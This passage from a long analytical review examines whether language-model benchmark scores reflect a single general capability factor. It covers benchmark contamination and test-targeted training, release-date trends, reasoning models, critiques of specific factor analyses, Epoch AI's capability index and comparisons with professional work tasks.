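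Post-training had opposite effects on different benchmarks. Models that used a chat template did much better on the IFEval factor but worse on the MuSR factor. Hardy and colleagues suggest that learning to follow instructions may impair flexible reasoning. Alternatively, the conversational format itself may make MuSR questions harder for some models. Either effect would weaken the correlation between IFEval and MuSR, and therefore the general factor. Instruction tuning had also moved two of Burnell and colleagues' factors in opposite directions.

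After these controls, rankings by the general factor correlated at 0.86 with the leaderboard's rankings. Most models in the leaderboard's top 10% were also in the top 10% by the general factor, but only one model in its top 1% stayed in the top 1%. The highest leaderboard positions evidently depended on more than general performance.

### Two explanations of a stable slope

The high reliability of the general factor's slope is consistent with two views of the factor. The factor may just be model size, or larger models may have more of some real ability that raises their scores on all the benchmarks. Either way, factor scores would rise steadily with size whichever questions a researcher chose. Similarly, people with more muscle can usually lift heavier weights, even though strength and muscle mass are different things.

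A slope can also be stable when models of the same size score very differently. If each tenfold increase in parameters added 5 points to the average score, the slope would be stable even if models of equal size typically differed by 15 points.

Those differences distinguish the two explanations. The correlations that remained after Kearns removed the effect of size are evidence against the view that the factor is only size. They do not show that the remaining factor is an ability, since better training data, shared ancestry or preparation for the benchmarks could also produce it.

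### Training aimed at benchmarks

Contamination means that a benchmark's own questions were in a model's training data. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues distinguish it from training on the test task, which means using knowledge of the benchmarks to choose training data. They regard training on the test task as acceptable, or at least unavoidable. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a direct way to choose such data. A program scores a sample of documents by their similarity to benchmark questions, and a classifier trained on those scores selects similar documents from the full collection.

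Preparation of this kind could raise or lower the correlations. If some developers prepare their models for every benchmark and others for none, the prepared models will do better on all of them and the correlations will rise. If one developer concentrates on mathematics and another on reading, the correlations will fall.

There is good evidence that a shared format can raise scores together. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared base models trained before and after November 2023. For the same training compute, the newer models scored about 7 percentage points higher on MMLU and 19 higher on GSM8K. After the researchers fine-tuned all 56 models on the same data for each type of task, the differences shrank to about half a point.

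Much of the newer models' advantage on MMLU came from skill at multiple-choice questions. The usual method for ARC (a set of school science questions) and Hellaswag compares the probability a model assigns to each answer as a continuation, without listing the options. Newer and older models did about equally well with this method. When the researchers listed the four options and asked for a choice, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on Hellaswag. Their lead on MMLU nearly disappeared when the researchers stopped listing the options.

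A skill like this would strengthen a general factor even if the models did not differ in knowledge or reasoning. But it probably explains only a small part of the factor in the 2024 study, because the MMLU tests correlated almost as strongly with the other tests as with one another.

Across a wider set of benchmarks, uneven preparation for the tests seems to lower the correlations. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, then fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each benchmark's training questions and tested the copies. After fine-tuning, the model rankings agreed more closely for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. On average, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time before fine-tuning and 88% after.

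The first principal component's share of the variance rose from 70% to 86%. Among the 26 Qwen models, which all come from one developer, it rose from 74% to 93%. So a strong general component does not require a mix of unrelated model families, although these Qwen models ranged in size from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters.

One objection is that identical fine-tuning might make the models more alike. To check this, Zhang and colleagues measured how well the models predicted new text before the fine-tuning. The ranking by this measure agreed closely with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning for base models, but much less closely for instruction-tuned models. Models that score at the guessing level are ranked mostly at random, so fine-tuning may also have improved agreement between rankings just by raising weak models above that level.

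The component was stronger after the models were equally prepared, but Zhang and colleagues found that it also rose with training compute. Its greater strength is not necessarily evidence of ability, because removing differences in preparation may leave scale as the main difference between the models.

Many fine-tuned models may differ from their base model mostly in how well prepared they are for the test. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, gave models practice on mathematics benchmarks before testing them. The models received one question with its answer. On each remaining question, training rewarded the answer that the model gave most often. In published results, fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model led the original by an average of 27 percentage points. When the original and the fine-tuned versions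 had all practiced, the lead almost vanished. One exception, a version trained on the outputs of the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, kept an advantage.

If this result holds more widely, much of the variation among fine-tuned models on a leaderboard comes from differences in preparation. These models would then provide less independent evidence about ability than their different scores suggest. However, the experiment covered mainly mathematics and a few base models, and fine-tuning for other purposes may have different effects.

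Contamination of training data with test questions could strengthen both the general factor and its relationship with model size. According to *The Contamination Paradox*, how much of a test a model memorises depends on its number of parameters and on how much memorising the test would reduce its training loss. If several benchmarks leaked into every model's training data, larger models would gain more on all of them. But the paper also cites a 2025 study in which contamination had little or no effect on models trained on very large amounts of text for their size, as leading models commonly are.

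Outsiders usually cannot measure how much contamination contributes to the correlations. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found that most developers publish no figures on the overlap between their training data and the benchmarks. Other researchers cannot calculate the overlap without the training data.

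## How the factor changed as reasoning models arrived

Release date can also make benchmark scores rise together. Newer models usually beat older ones at almost everything, because developers have more computing power, better data and better training methods each year. A sample that runs from 2019 to 2025 contains weak early models and strong late ones, and they will rank in much the same order on most benchmarks. Age has the same effect on test scores in a sample that mixes six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds.

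Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between the benchmarks in its database. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. The group warns that a wide range of release dates raises such figures. One of its benchmarks covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and models that far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Another covers only models released since December 2024, so its rankings can differ more from those of other benchmarks.

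Developers of the leading models seldom publish parameter counts. Among these models, release date is related to the general factor much as size is in studies of open models. In Zhu's data from July 2026, release date accounted for about half of the variance in the first factor (R² of 0.505). Kearns's figure for model size and the dominant factor was 0.474.

### Removing the time trend

Krakauer collected scores for 39 models on 14 benchmarks, mostly from developers' technical reports. Only 42% of the possible scores were available. The main analysis used the 19 models with results on all five of MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies a mean correlation between benchmarks of about 0.87.

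To remove the trend, Krakauer fitted a straight line for each benchmark, predicting a model's score from its release date. Date accounted for 47% of the variance in GSM8K scores and 72% in GPQA Diamond scores. MATH scores rose fastest, by 34 percentage points a year, and MMLU scores slowest, by 9. Krakauer then repeated the component analysis on the residuals, which measure how much better or worse a model did than expected for its date. The first component's share fell to 77% and the mean correlation to 0.71, but all ten correlations were still positive, meaning that models that did better than expected on one benchmark tended to do so on the others.

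It is hard to know how close 77% is to the right figure. Zhu points out that the time trend includes real progress, so removing it also removes real differences between models. But a straight line cannot fit scores that level off near 100%, so some of the shared growth may remain in the residuals.

Krakauer also analysed shorter periods separately, because release date should explain little of the difference between models released within a few months of each other. The table gives the first component's share of the variance, with the number of models in brackets. The four-benchmark set leaves out GPQA Diamond.

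| Period | Five benchmarks | Four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | – | 79% (3) |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 92% (7) | 92% (8) |
| April to September 2024 | 77% (7) | 80% (7) |
| From September 2024 | – | 64% (4) |

Krakauer calls this pattern the rise and fall of the general factor. According to Krakauer, every developer in 2023 and early 2024 improved its models the same way, by making them larger and training them on more data, so all skills improved together. Developers then began to specialise, with mixture-of-experts designs, extra training on code, tool use and, finally, models that reason at length before answering. Krakauer concludes that the dimensions of capability are "expanding and diversifying", but describes the results as provisional because the samples are so small.

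A revised version of *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) is less cautious, citing the fall from 92% to 64% as evidence that scaling has made models more specialised rather than more general.

### How longer reasoning could separate skills

A reasoning model writes a long series of intermediate steps before answering. Developers train such models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and works best on problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and code. Many of these models let the user choose how much reasoning the model does.

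Before reasoning models, developers improved models mainly by making them larger and training them on more text, which raised both knowledge and problem-solving. Letting a model think longer is a second way to improve it, and it should help problem-solving much more than knowledge, because a model cannot work out an obscure fact that it has not stored.

A small example shows how this could affect the correlations. Suppose scores on a knowledge test depend only on a model's scale, s, and scores on two reasoning tests depend on s + t, where t is the benefit from longer thinking. If s and t are unrelated and vary equally, the knowledge test correlates with each reasoning test at:

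1 / √(1 + 1) = 0.71

The two reasoning tests still correlate perfectly with each other, so a second dimension appears. If no model thinks at length, or if all benefit equally from doing so, t doesn't vary and all three tests correlate perfectly. This effect would therefore be largest while reasoning and non-reasoning models are both common, and could fade later.

There is good evidence that longer reasoning does little for factual recall. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) tested 14 reasoning models on three sets of factual questions without access to outside sources. OpenAI's o4-mini produced more than eight times as much reasoning at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed. Two models gained 3 to 5 percentage points on the set that required combining several facts, but only from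 the low to the medium setting.

Some models gave more wrong answers when they thought for longer, mainly because they attempted questions that they had previously declined. For one open model, such questions accounted for 95% of the new errors on SimpleQA. The researchers also give a theoretical reason why longer thinking did not help. Thinking only processes what a fixed model already contains, so it cannot add information about a fact that the model could not infer. They note that some thinking can still be better than none.

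On broader tests, longer thinking raises all the scores, though unevenly. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested 11 models at several thinking levels on problems that each require several skills. On its ability scale, the best and worst configurations were about 3 points apart. The table shows the average gain at each step.

| Type of problem | Low to medium | Medium to high |
|---|---|---|
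| Spatial and intuitive | 0.42 | 0.12–0.13 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Logical reasoning | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Following constraints | 0.17 | 0.21 |

Problems that depended on world knowledge gained only 0.12 to 0.13 at the second step. But a setting that raises every score also adds to the general factor. In this study, each configuration's ability on one type of problem was usually close to its overall ability, partly by design, because most problems draw on several skills.

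*LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions of DeepSeek and Claude models on competitive programming. The reasoning versions gained most on combinatorics and a good deal on knowledge-heavy problems, but relatively little on problems whose solution depends on making an observation. The division is therefore not simply between knowledge and reasoning.

Reasoning models could weaken the general factor, especially if the benchmarks include tests of pure factual recall. The evidence on whether they did so in 2024 comes from Krakauer's comparison between periods.

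### Testing the fall

Reasoning models arrived too late to explain the fall from 92% to 77%. Epoch AI dates the first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, to September 2024, the end of the period in which the share was 77%. Krakauer lists longer reasoning as one cause of the fall, but only the other kinds of specialisation on that list came early enough.

The fall may also be due to chance. The shares of 92% and 77% imply mean correlations between benchmarks of about 0.89 and 0.72. For any one pair, a difference of that size between two groups of seven models is less than one standard error. Averaging over ten pairs reduces the error only a little, because all ten correlations in each period come from the same seven models.

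Another possibility is that the later models were more alike in overall performance. Their average score was 80%, compared with 59% in the earlier period, so they had less room to differ. The earlier period included both Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest of the 19 models, and GPT-4. If the spread in general performance shrank to about 55% of its earlier width and nothing else changed, the mean correlation would fall from 0.89 to about 0.71 without any increase in specialisation.

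Krakauer argues that the time trend cannot explain the fall because there is almost no trend within six months. That is reasonable for the later period, but the earlier one lasted thirteen months, long enough for MATH scores to rise by more than 30 points at the average rate. Date therefore probably explains some of the 92%.

The 64% for the latest period is even weaker evidence, because it comes from only four models and four benchmarks. With so few models, the first component is always large. Random scores would give it about 60% of the variance on average for four models on four tests, and about 72% for three models. The first and last rows of the table, 79% and 64%, are both close to what chance would produce.

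For this latest period Krakauer also reports a second eigenvalue of 1.88, above the threshold of 1 in Kaiser's rule. But the eigenvalues for four benchmarks must add up to 4, and the first component accounts for 64% of that total, which leaves only 1.44 for the other three combined. The reported figure seems too high by a factor of 4/3, which can happen when a calculation divides by the number of models in one step and by one less than that number in another. The corrected value is about 1.41, again close to the average for random scores.

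Parallel analysis never retained a second component in Krakauer's data, and it could not be applied to the latest period. This is only weak evidence against the specialisation reading, because the data are too few to settle the matter and, here too, a strong first component left little room for a second. For the seven models from April to September 2024, tested on five benchmarks, the other four components had eigenvalues totalling 1.13, below the 1.80 that the second alone needed to pass. In six of the seven analyses, no second component could have qualified. The exception covered six benchmarks and only nine models, and its second eigenvalue was 1.49 against a threshold of 1.92.

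Krakauer's other sign of change is "the Great Rotation", a 6.4-degree shift in the weights of the five benchmarks in the first component when DeepSeek V3 entered the sample. The weights before and after have a similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so the component barely changed. Removing DeepSeek V3 from the full sample shifted the weights by 5.6 degrees, which suggests that one unusual model was responsible.

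The first component's share was still 79% in Zhu's data from July 2026, so later data do not show a collapse either. The models in Zhu's data also differ in release date, however, so the 79% is more comparable with Krakauer's 90% than with the 77%.

### Why the leftover correlations are negative

Krakauer removed the first component and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten residual correlations were negative, with a mean of −0.24. Krakauer infers that, apart from the general factor, skills trade off against each other, so improving one weakens another.

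But a mean close to −0.24 is what the arithmetic requires. Suppose p benchmarks load equally on the first component. Removing the component then amounts to subtracting each model's own average from each of its standardised scores, so the residuals of every model add up to zero. A sum that is always zero has no variance. If v is the average variance of the residuals and c is their average covariance:

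0 = pv + p(p − 1)c

c / v = −1 / (p − 1)

When the residuals have equal variances, c / v is their mean correlation, which is −0.25 for five benchmarks. The loadings in Krakauer's analysis were nearly equal, with weights between 0.44 and 0.46, so the mean correlation had to be close to −0.25 whether or not the models had any trade-offs.

On the four-benchmark set, four of the six residual correlations had the same sign in both middle periods, and all four were negative. Krakauer takes this stability as a sign of genuine trade-offs. The same arithmetic weakens this argument too, because with four benchmarks the residual correlations must average about −0.33 in each period, so most pairs would be negative both times anyway.

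The individual correlations are more informative than their mean. Questionnaire designers compare each residual correlation with the average rather than with zero. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, for example, treats two questions as related beyond the main trait if their residual correlation is more than 0.2 above the average. Two of Krakauer's pairs are well above this threshold: MATH with GPQA Diamond, at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval, at 0.53. Krakauer calls the first group reasoning and the second execution.

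The groups may well be real, although 19 models is a small sample for this purpose and the second component, which separates the groups, explains only about 7% of the variance. They do not amount to a trade-off, because even the two benchmarks with the most negative residual correlation, GSM8K and GPQA Diamond (−0.80), correlated at +0.47 when Krakauer removed the time trend but kept the first component. A model that did better than expected for its date on one usually did better than expected on the other too.

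### A second dimension among leading models

Larger samples are better suited to finding a second dimension. Zhu regressed each of the twelve benchmarks on release date, as Krakauer had, and extracted three factors from the residuals. The first factor's share of the variance explained by all three fell from 74.5% before the adjustment to 59.6% after it. The 95% interval for this drop of 14.9 percentage points runs from −5.3 to 32.7, so the drop could be zero. It was 24.1 points when Zhu included only one entry for each base model instead of one for each reasoning setting.

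After the adjustment, the four benchmarks of professional work and tool use loaded mainly on the same factor, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. That factor is a plausible group factor, but parallel analysis still kept only one factor, and Zhu treats the pattern as exploratory. The third factor correlated at about 0.7 with each of the other two, which suggests that all three largely reflect one general dimension.

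Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied component analysis to the scores behind the group's capability index. It included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. The first component's weights were all positive, and it captured about half the variance, much less than in Krakauer's study. The wider variety of tasks, including video and computer control, probably explains much of the difference.

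The second component was borderline significant in a parallel analysis. It gave positive weights to tests in which a model carries out long tasks on a computer, and negative weights to vision tests and the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of advanced mathematics problems. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

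This dimension does not separate reasoning models from others. The five lowest-scoring models were GPT-5 and o4-mini, which reason at length, and three versions of GPT-4o, which do not. The analysis kept only each model's best score across reasoning settings, which would partly hide any such difference. It also filled in missing scores from the five most similar cases, which can make the components look stronger than they would with complete data.

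Epoch AI interprets the component as a result of Anthropic's priorities, and uses it to compare two explanations of the general dimension. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers can afford to supply them. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic's investment in coding had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind the index, cites the result as an example of what a single number leaves out.

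The uneven effect of reasoning models on progress supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that three of four measures jumped when reasoning models arrived, then grew two to three times as fast as before. All three are weighted towards mathematics and programming, where developers have concentrated their reinforcement learning. The fourth, based on unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

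Claudiness has changed since. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compared Claude models' scores in each subject with their overall scores. Claude models still had an advantage in software in May 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 scored within one point of their overall level in mathematics, where earlier models had been further behind. The subject scores can be used to compare developers in this way, but not to tell whether mathematics and software are diverging in general, because, as Epoch AI explains, the method scales every subject to rise at the same overall pace.

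By mid-2026, Anthropic's models were no longer weak in advanced mathematics. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on the benchmark's hardest level, against about 75% for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored below 10% on that level in early 2026. If strength in software had come at the expense of mathematics, a gain this large should have reduced Anthropic's lead in coding. A second dimension that depends on what one company has chosen to work on can disappear within a few model releases.

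## What a single ability score predicts

A general factor summarises the tests used to derive it, but it is more informative if it also predicts how language models will do on other tests. These predictions can also help check whether the factor is only model size. If it were, factor scores would be an imperfect copy of parameter count, and parameter count would predict a new test at least as well. If factor scores predict better, they must contain information that parameter count lacks.

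### Forecasts from benchmark components

Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto introduced this kind of forecast in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. A scaling law based on compute applies to one family of models at a time, and most open families have only three to five sizes. Ruan and colleagues replaced compute with the principal components of benchmark scores so they could fit one curve to many families.

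Their main data covered 77 base models from 21 families and eight benchmarks, including MMLU, Hellaswag, GSM8K and HumanEval. The first component captured nearly 80% of the variance and was a weighted average of all the benchmarks. The second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mostly programming. Together the three captured about 97%.

A forecast takes four steps:

1. Choose a target task that is not among the benchmarks, and set the stronger models aside. The usual cutoff was the training compute of Llama 2 7B, which left 47 models for fitting and 30 for checking.
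2. Calculate the components from the weaker models' benchmark scores. This gives each model three numbers, S₁, S₂ and S₃.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates these numbers to the weaker models' accuracy on the target task.
4. Put the stronger models' component scores into the same formula, and compare the predictions with their actual accuracy.

Leaving out an adjustment that rarely mattered, the curve in the third step is:

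accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−P)), where P = α + β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃

Predicted accuracy is 2% when P is −4, 50% when P is 0 and 98% when P is 4. A steady rise in P can therefore look like a sudden jump in accuracy, especially when the plot includes only a few models. Other researchers had described such jumps as "emergent" abilities that nobody could foresee from small models.

Ruan and colleagues tried the method on four of these tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, three-digit subtraction and two-digit multiplication. For the two arithmetic tasks, they dropped GSM8K from the benchmarks because it requires the same skills, and lowered the cutoff because too many of the weaker models were near 100% accuracy. The components predicted the stronger models' accuracy much better than training compute did, and parameter count predicted it less well than compute.

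The researchers published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. Most forecasts held up well, though those for GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning were somewhat off. This later check is better evidence than the original tests because the researchers could not adjust the method after seeing the results.

They also forecast GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, using only weaker models. In these tasks a model has to take a series of actions, not just answer a question. The forecasts were accurate but covered only a handful of models, the top 10% on each collection.

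A model's size and training compute can be poor guides to its benchmark scores. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and took more than twice as much compute to train as Qwen1.5 7B, but it scored 31% on MMLU, while Qwen1.5 7B scored 62%. On Hellaswag they were almost level, at 76% and 79%. Component scores reflect how well each developer turned compute into performance, and Ruan and colleagues think this is probably why component scores predicted better than size or compute.

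The forecasts support a single general score less strongly than the 80% figure suggests, because they used three components. The researchers compared forecasts using one to four components and found that three were the most reliable. They report an advantage over compute only for forecasts using several components. Programming scores had an especially large weight in the forecasts for agent tasks.

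### Predicting held-out subtasks

Kearns made a similar comparison with the 4,395 leaderboard models and 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, holding out each subtask in turn and taking the predictors from the other 18. One method used five factor scores from the structured capabilities model, another used five principal components, and the third used only the logarithm of parameter count. Kearns fitted each method to the models with the lowest 80% of scores on the held-out subtask, then predicted the scores of the top 20%.

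The table shows the mean squared error of these predictions, measured on the transformed scores. Lower is better.

| Predictor | Mean of all 19 subtasks | Mean without temporal sequences | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five factor scores | 1.156 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Five principal components | 1.473 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Model size | 3.561 | 2.35 | 1.76 |

The temporal sequences subtask, in which the model works out when an event could have happened, strongly affects the average errors. The errors in predicting scores on this subtask were 5.9 using factor scores, 10.1 using components and 25.3 using model size. This subtask alone accounts for about 70% of the difference in average error between factor scores and components.

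Kearns presents the factor scores' lower error as an improvement on Ruan and colleagues' method, but reports that the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.637). That test treats the two sets of errors as unrelated samples, although both methods predicted the same subtasks. Comparing the methods subtask by subtask gives p ≈ 0.18, which is still not significant. The factor scores did better on 12 subtasks and worse on seven.

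The gap between either method and model size is much more convincing. Size gave the largest error on all 19 subtasks, and the error from factor scores was about a quarter as large on the typical subtask. The principal components give the cleaner comparison because Kearns calculated them without any information about size, which the structured model includes.

The principal components predict scores on a held-out subtask much better than model size does. They could not do this if all their useful information came from size, so the result is evidence against Kearns's own view that the general factor is a proxy for size. Kearns takes the same view of the first principal component, which captured at least 73% of the variance whichever subtask was held out.

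The other four components might have supplied the advantage. Kearns gives details for one subtask, naming shapes from drawing code, where only the first component had a meaningful relationship with the held-out scores. Predicting those scores from the components gave an error of 0.47, compared with 1.28 from parameter count. So a single general score probably predicts better than parameter count, at least on that subtask.

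The extra information may not be about ability. All 19 subtasks come from one benchmark and use multiple-choice questions, so skill with the format would carry over from one to another. The near-copies in Kearns's data could also improve the predictions. If a model and its near-copy fall on opposite sides of the 80% line, their similar component scores help predict one from the other, while parameter count only groups them with all the models of that size.

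Differences in the amount of training data are probably not the whole explanation, because Ruan and colleagues' components also predicted better than compute did. Besides ability, the remaining possible explanations are data quality, training methods and preparation for benchmarks.

### Epoch AI's capability index

Ruan and colleagues used the data to determine how many components they needed, whereas Epoch AI assumed a single dimension from the start when it built the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test because it is meant to capture a broad capability that is useful for many tasks. The index allows comparisons between models that have never been tested on the same benchmarks, including old and new models that no single benchmark would suit.

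*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

This is the same S-shaped curve, where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

When several models have taken the same benchmark, their scores on it make it possible to compare the other benchmarks they have taken. Suppose an old model has taken an easy test and a medium one, and a new model has taken the medium test and a hard one. The medium test shows how far apart the models are, and their other scores then show how far apart the easy and hard tests are. A computer finds the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the scores at once.

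The paper's data contained 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. It included only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixes them in the public index by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

According to the formula, a model with a higher C should score higher on every benchmark. The formula has one factor, a curved relationship between C and scores, and no group factors. The researchers acknowledge that capability is not really one-dimensional and say they assumed it was for simplicity. The index cannot show that a general factor exists, because the calculation would give every model a value of C even if its skills were unrelated.

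The formula's average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. This is some evidence that a single ability score accounts for benchmark results, but the figures measure fit rather than prediction because the same scores helped determine the models' capabilities.

A better test used time horizons, which the research organisation METR estimates. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model can complete at a given success rate. The researchers fitted a line to about 60% of the models with known horizons and tested it on the rest. Capability predicted the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. GPQA Diamond alone had an R² of 0.75, and the median for 18 single benchmarks was 0.62.

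Combining benchmarks evidently predicted time horizons better than a typical single benchmark did. By the fitted formula, the difference in capability between GPT-4 and GPT-5 corresponds to tasks about 48 times as long. However, capability scores and time horizons both rise with release date, so the date alone might also predict the horizons well.

The choice of benchmarks also affects what the index measures. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its influence without adding any questions. The researchers think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that developers of open models prepare them for benchmarks more aggressively, which would make those models look closer to the best closed ones than they are.

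### Models with similar scores and different strengths

On SWE-bench Verified, which tests fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than the one-dimensional formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* treats these differences as weak evidence that the developers had different priorities, which is consistent with Epoch AI's component analysis.

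Epoch AI's subject scores can rank two models in the opposite order from their overall scores. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164. GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Someone choosing a model for programming by its overall score would have picked the one with the lower software engineering score.

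Differences of one or two points are also unstable. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166 in October, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Epoch AI recalculates the whole index when it adds results, so a model's score can shift slightly even if nobody has retested it.

In October 2026, Epoch AI also compared six models on 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Staff graded the results by the standards they apply to human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each. Their index scores were also close, so the index was consistent with the work results for these two models.

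The index and the work tasks agreed less well a month later, when *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) compared the successors of those two models. The successors roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the work tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

A 17-point gap is compatible with a strong general factor. Suppose scores on the work tasks have a standard deviation of 25 points across a wide range of models, and the index explains 80% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of about 11 points (25 × √0.2). For two models with the same index score, the difference between their work scores has a standard deviation of about 16 points (11 × √2), so a gap of 17 points would be quite ordinary.

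The same calculation shows that an index may be of little help in choosing between the best models. It can separate strong models from weak ones very well, but the leading models differ little in overall capability, so their particular strengths matter more. Chance also matters when there are few tasks. If the gap between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across 11 tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of about 7.5 points.

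A high index score does not mean that a model is good enough for a job. In the November comparison, none of the six models, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The index ranks models against one another, and no score on it corresponds to competent human work. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and have trouble identifying the most important findings.

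Hong and colleagues give two reasons, besides training for the benchmarks, why models can score well without being as capable of useful work. Designers often base a benchmark's difficulty on what earlier models could do rather than on what people can do, and they favour tasks that are easy to grade. Epoch AI's tasks required the models to gather context and use tools, but a single organisation both supplied and graded them.

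Another test of professional work gave a different order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. The researchers chose fields where they expected the best models to have the most economic impact. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, ahead of Fable 5.2, despite doing badly at software engineering. The order of the two models depended on which work the testers chose, so adding a single score for "real work" to the index would not solve the problem.

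## Whether benchmarks measure human abilities in machines

A benchmark can predict how language models will do on other tests without measuring the ability in its name. Gignac and Szodorai describe a test as valid if its scores can justifiably be interpreted as a sign of a particular attribute, such as intelligence. A test must be reliable to be valid, but reliability is not enough. The tests in the 2024 study had a median reliability of 0.97, so they measured something consistently, but a consistent score on a test of "fluid reasoning" could still come from memory or from practice with the format.

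### Convergent and discriminant validity

Psychologists use two kinds of correlation to check what a test measures. Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly with one another (convergent validity), and tests of different abilities should correlate less strongly (discriminant validity). If several benchmarks measure mathematical ability, models' scores on them should correlate more with one another than with scores on history trivia. A strong general factor raises all the correlations, so the difference between the two kinds matters more than how high the correlations are.

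In the correlations that Ilić and Gignac published, the five mathematical tests correlated as strongly with the two history tests as with one another, with a mean of 0.64 in both cases. Some of the mathematical tests were short and less reliable, which lowers correlations. Correcting for reliability raises the mean to about 0.75 among the mathematical tests and about 0.71 between mathematics and history, which is still a small gap.

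The same check is possible for all four abilities in the study. The table gives the mean correlation between tests with the same ability label (in bold) and between tests with different labels.

| | Fluid reasoning | Quantitative knowledge | Reading and writing | Domain knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning | **0.55** | | | |
| Quantitative knowledge | 0.58 | **0.67** | | |
| Reading and writing | 0.71 | 0.63 | **0.91** | |
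| Domain knowledge | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.93 | **0.98** |

Only the knowledge tests correlated more strongly with one another than with every other group. The fluid reasoning tests did worst, correlating at 0.55 with one another and 0.74 with the knowledge tests, or about 0.61 and 0.81 after correcting for reliability. The four-ability model's failure is therefore not surprising. Some of the contrast may come from the two clusters of models on the history and knowledge tests.

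### The ability labels in the 2024 study

Hellaswag is the clearest example of a test that may be mislabeled. Ilić and Gignac classed it as fluid reasoning, which they define as using reasoning to solve unfamiliar or novel problems. In one of its questions, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the right continuation is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again. But developers train language models to continue text, so few tasks are more familiar to them than choosing a likely continuation. Hellaswag scores correlated at 0.95 with scores on Winogrande, which Ilić and Gignac classed as reading and writing, but at only 0.45 and 0.58 with the other two tests of fluid reasoning.

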